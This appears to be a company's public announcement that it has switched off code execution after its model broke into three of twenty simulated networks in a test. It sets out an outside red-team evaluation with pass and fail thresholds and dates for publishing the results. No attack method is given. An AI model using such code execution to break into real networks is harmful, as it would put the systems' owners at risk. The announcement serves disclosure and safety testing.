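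> At 2 p.m. today, 2 November, we switched off code execution for all customers. About 300 of our 5,000 business customers use it. Everything else works as before. In a recent test, the model used this function to break into three of twenty simulated networks. We don't yet know whether it would give a real attacker anything that free hacking tools don't. We think there is about a 5% chance that it creates a serious danger, so this restriction will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. We are imposing it anyway because an attack could do far more damage than a few weeks without the function. An outside security firm will now test the model on 100 new networks and compare it with free tools. The firm expects a dangerous model to pass this test less than one time in ten. If the model breaks into no more networks than the free tools do, we will switch code execution back on within two working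 days. If it breaks into at least ten more, we will keep the function off and decide whether to withdraw the model. We will publish the result and a new estimate of the danger on 30 November, even if the testing is unfinished. If the result is unclear, code execution will stay off until a second review on 29 January, and we will explain why. If we were wrong, we will say so and describe what we have changed in our tests.
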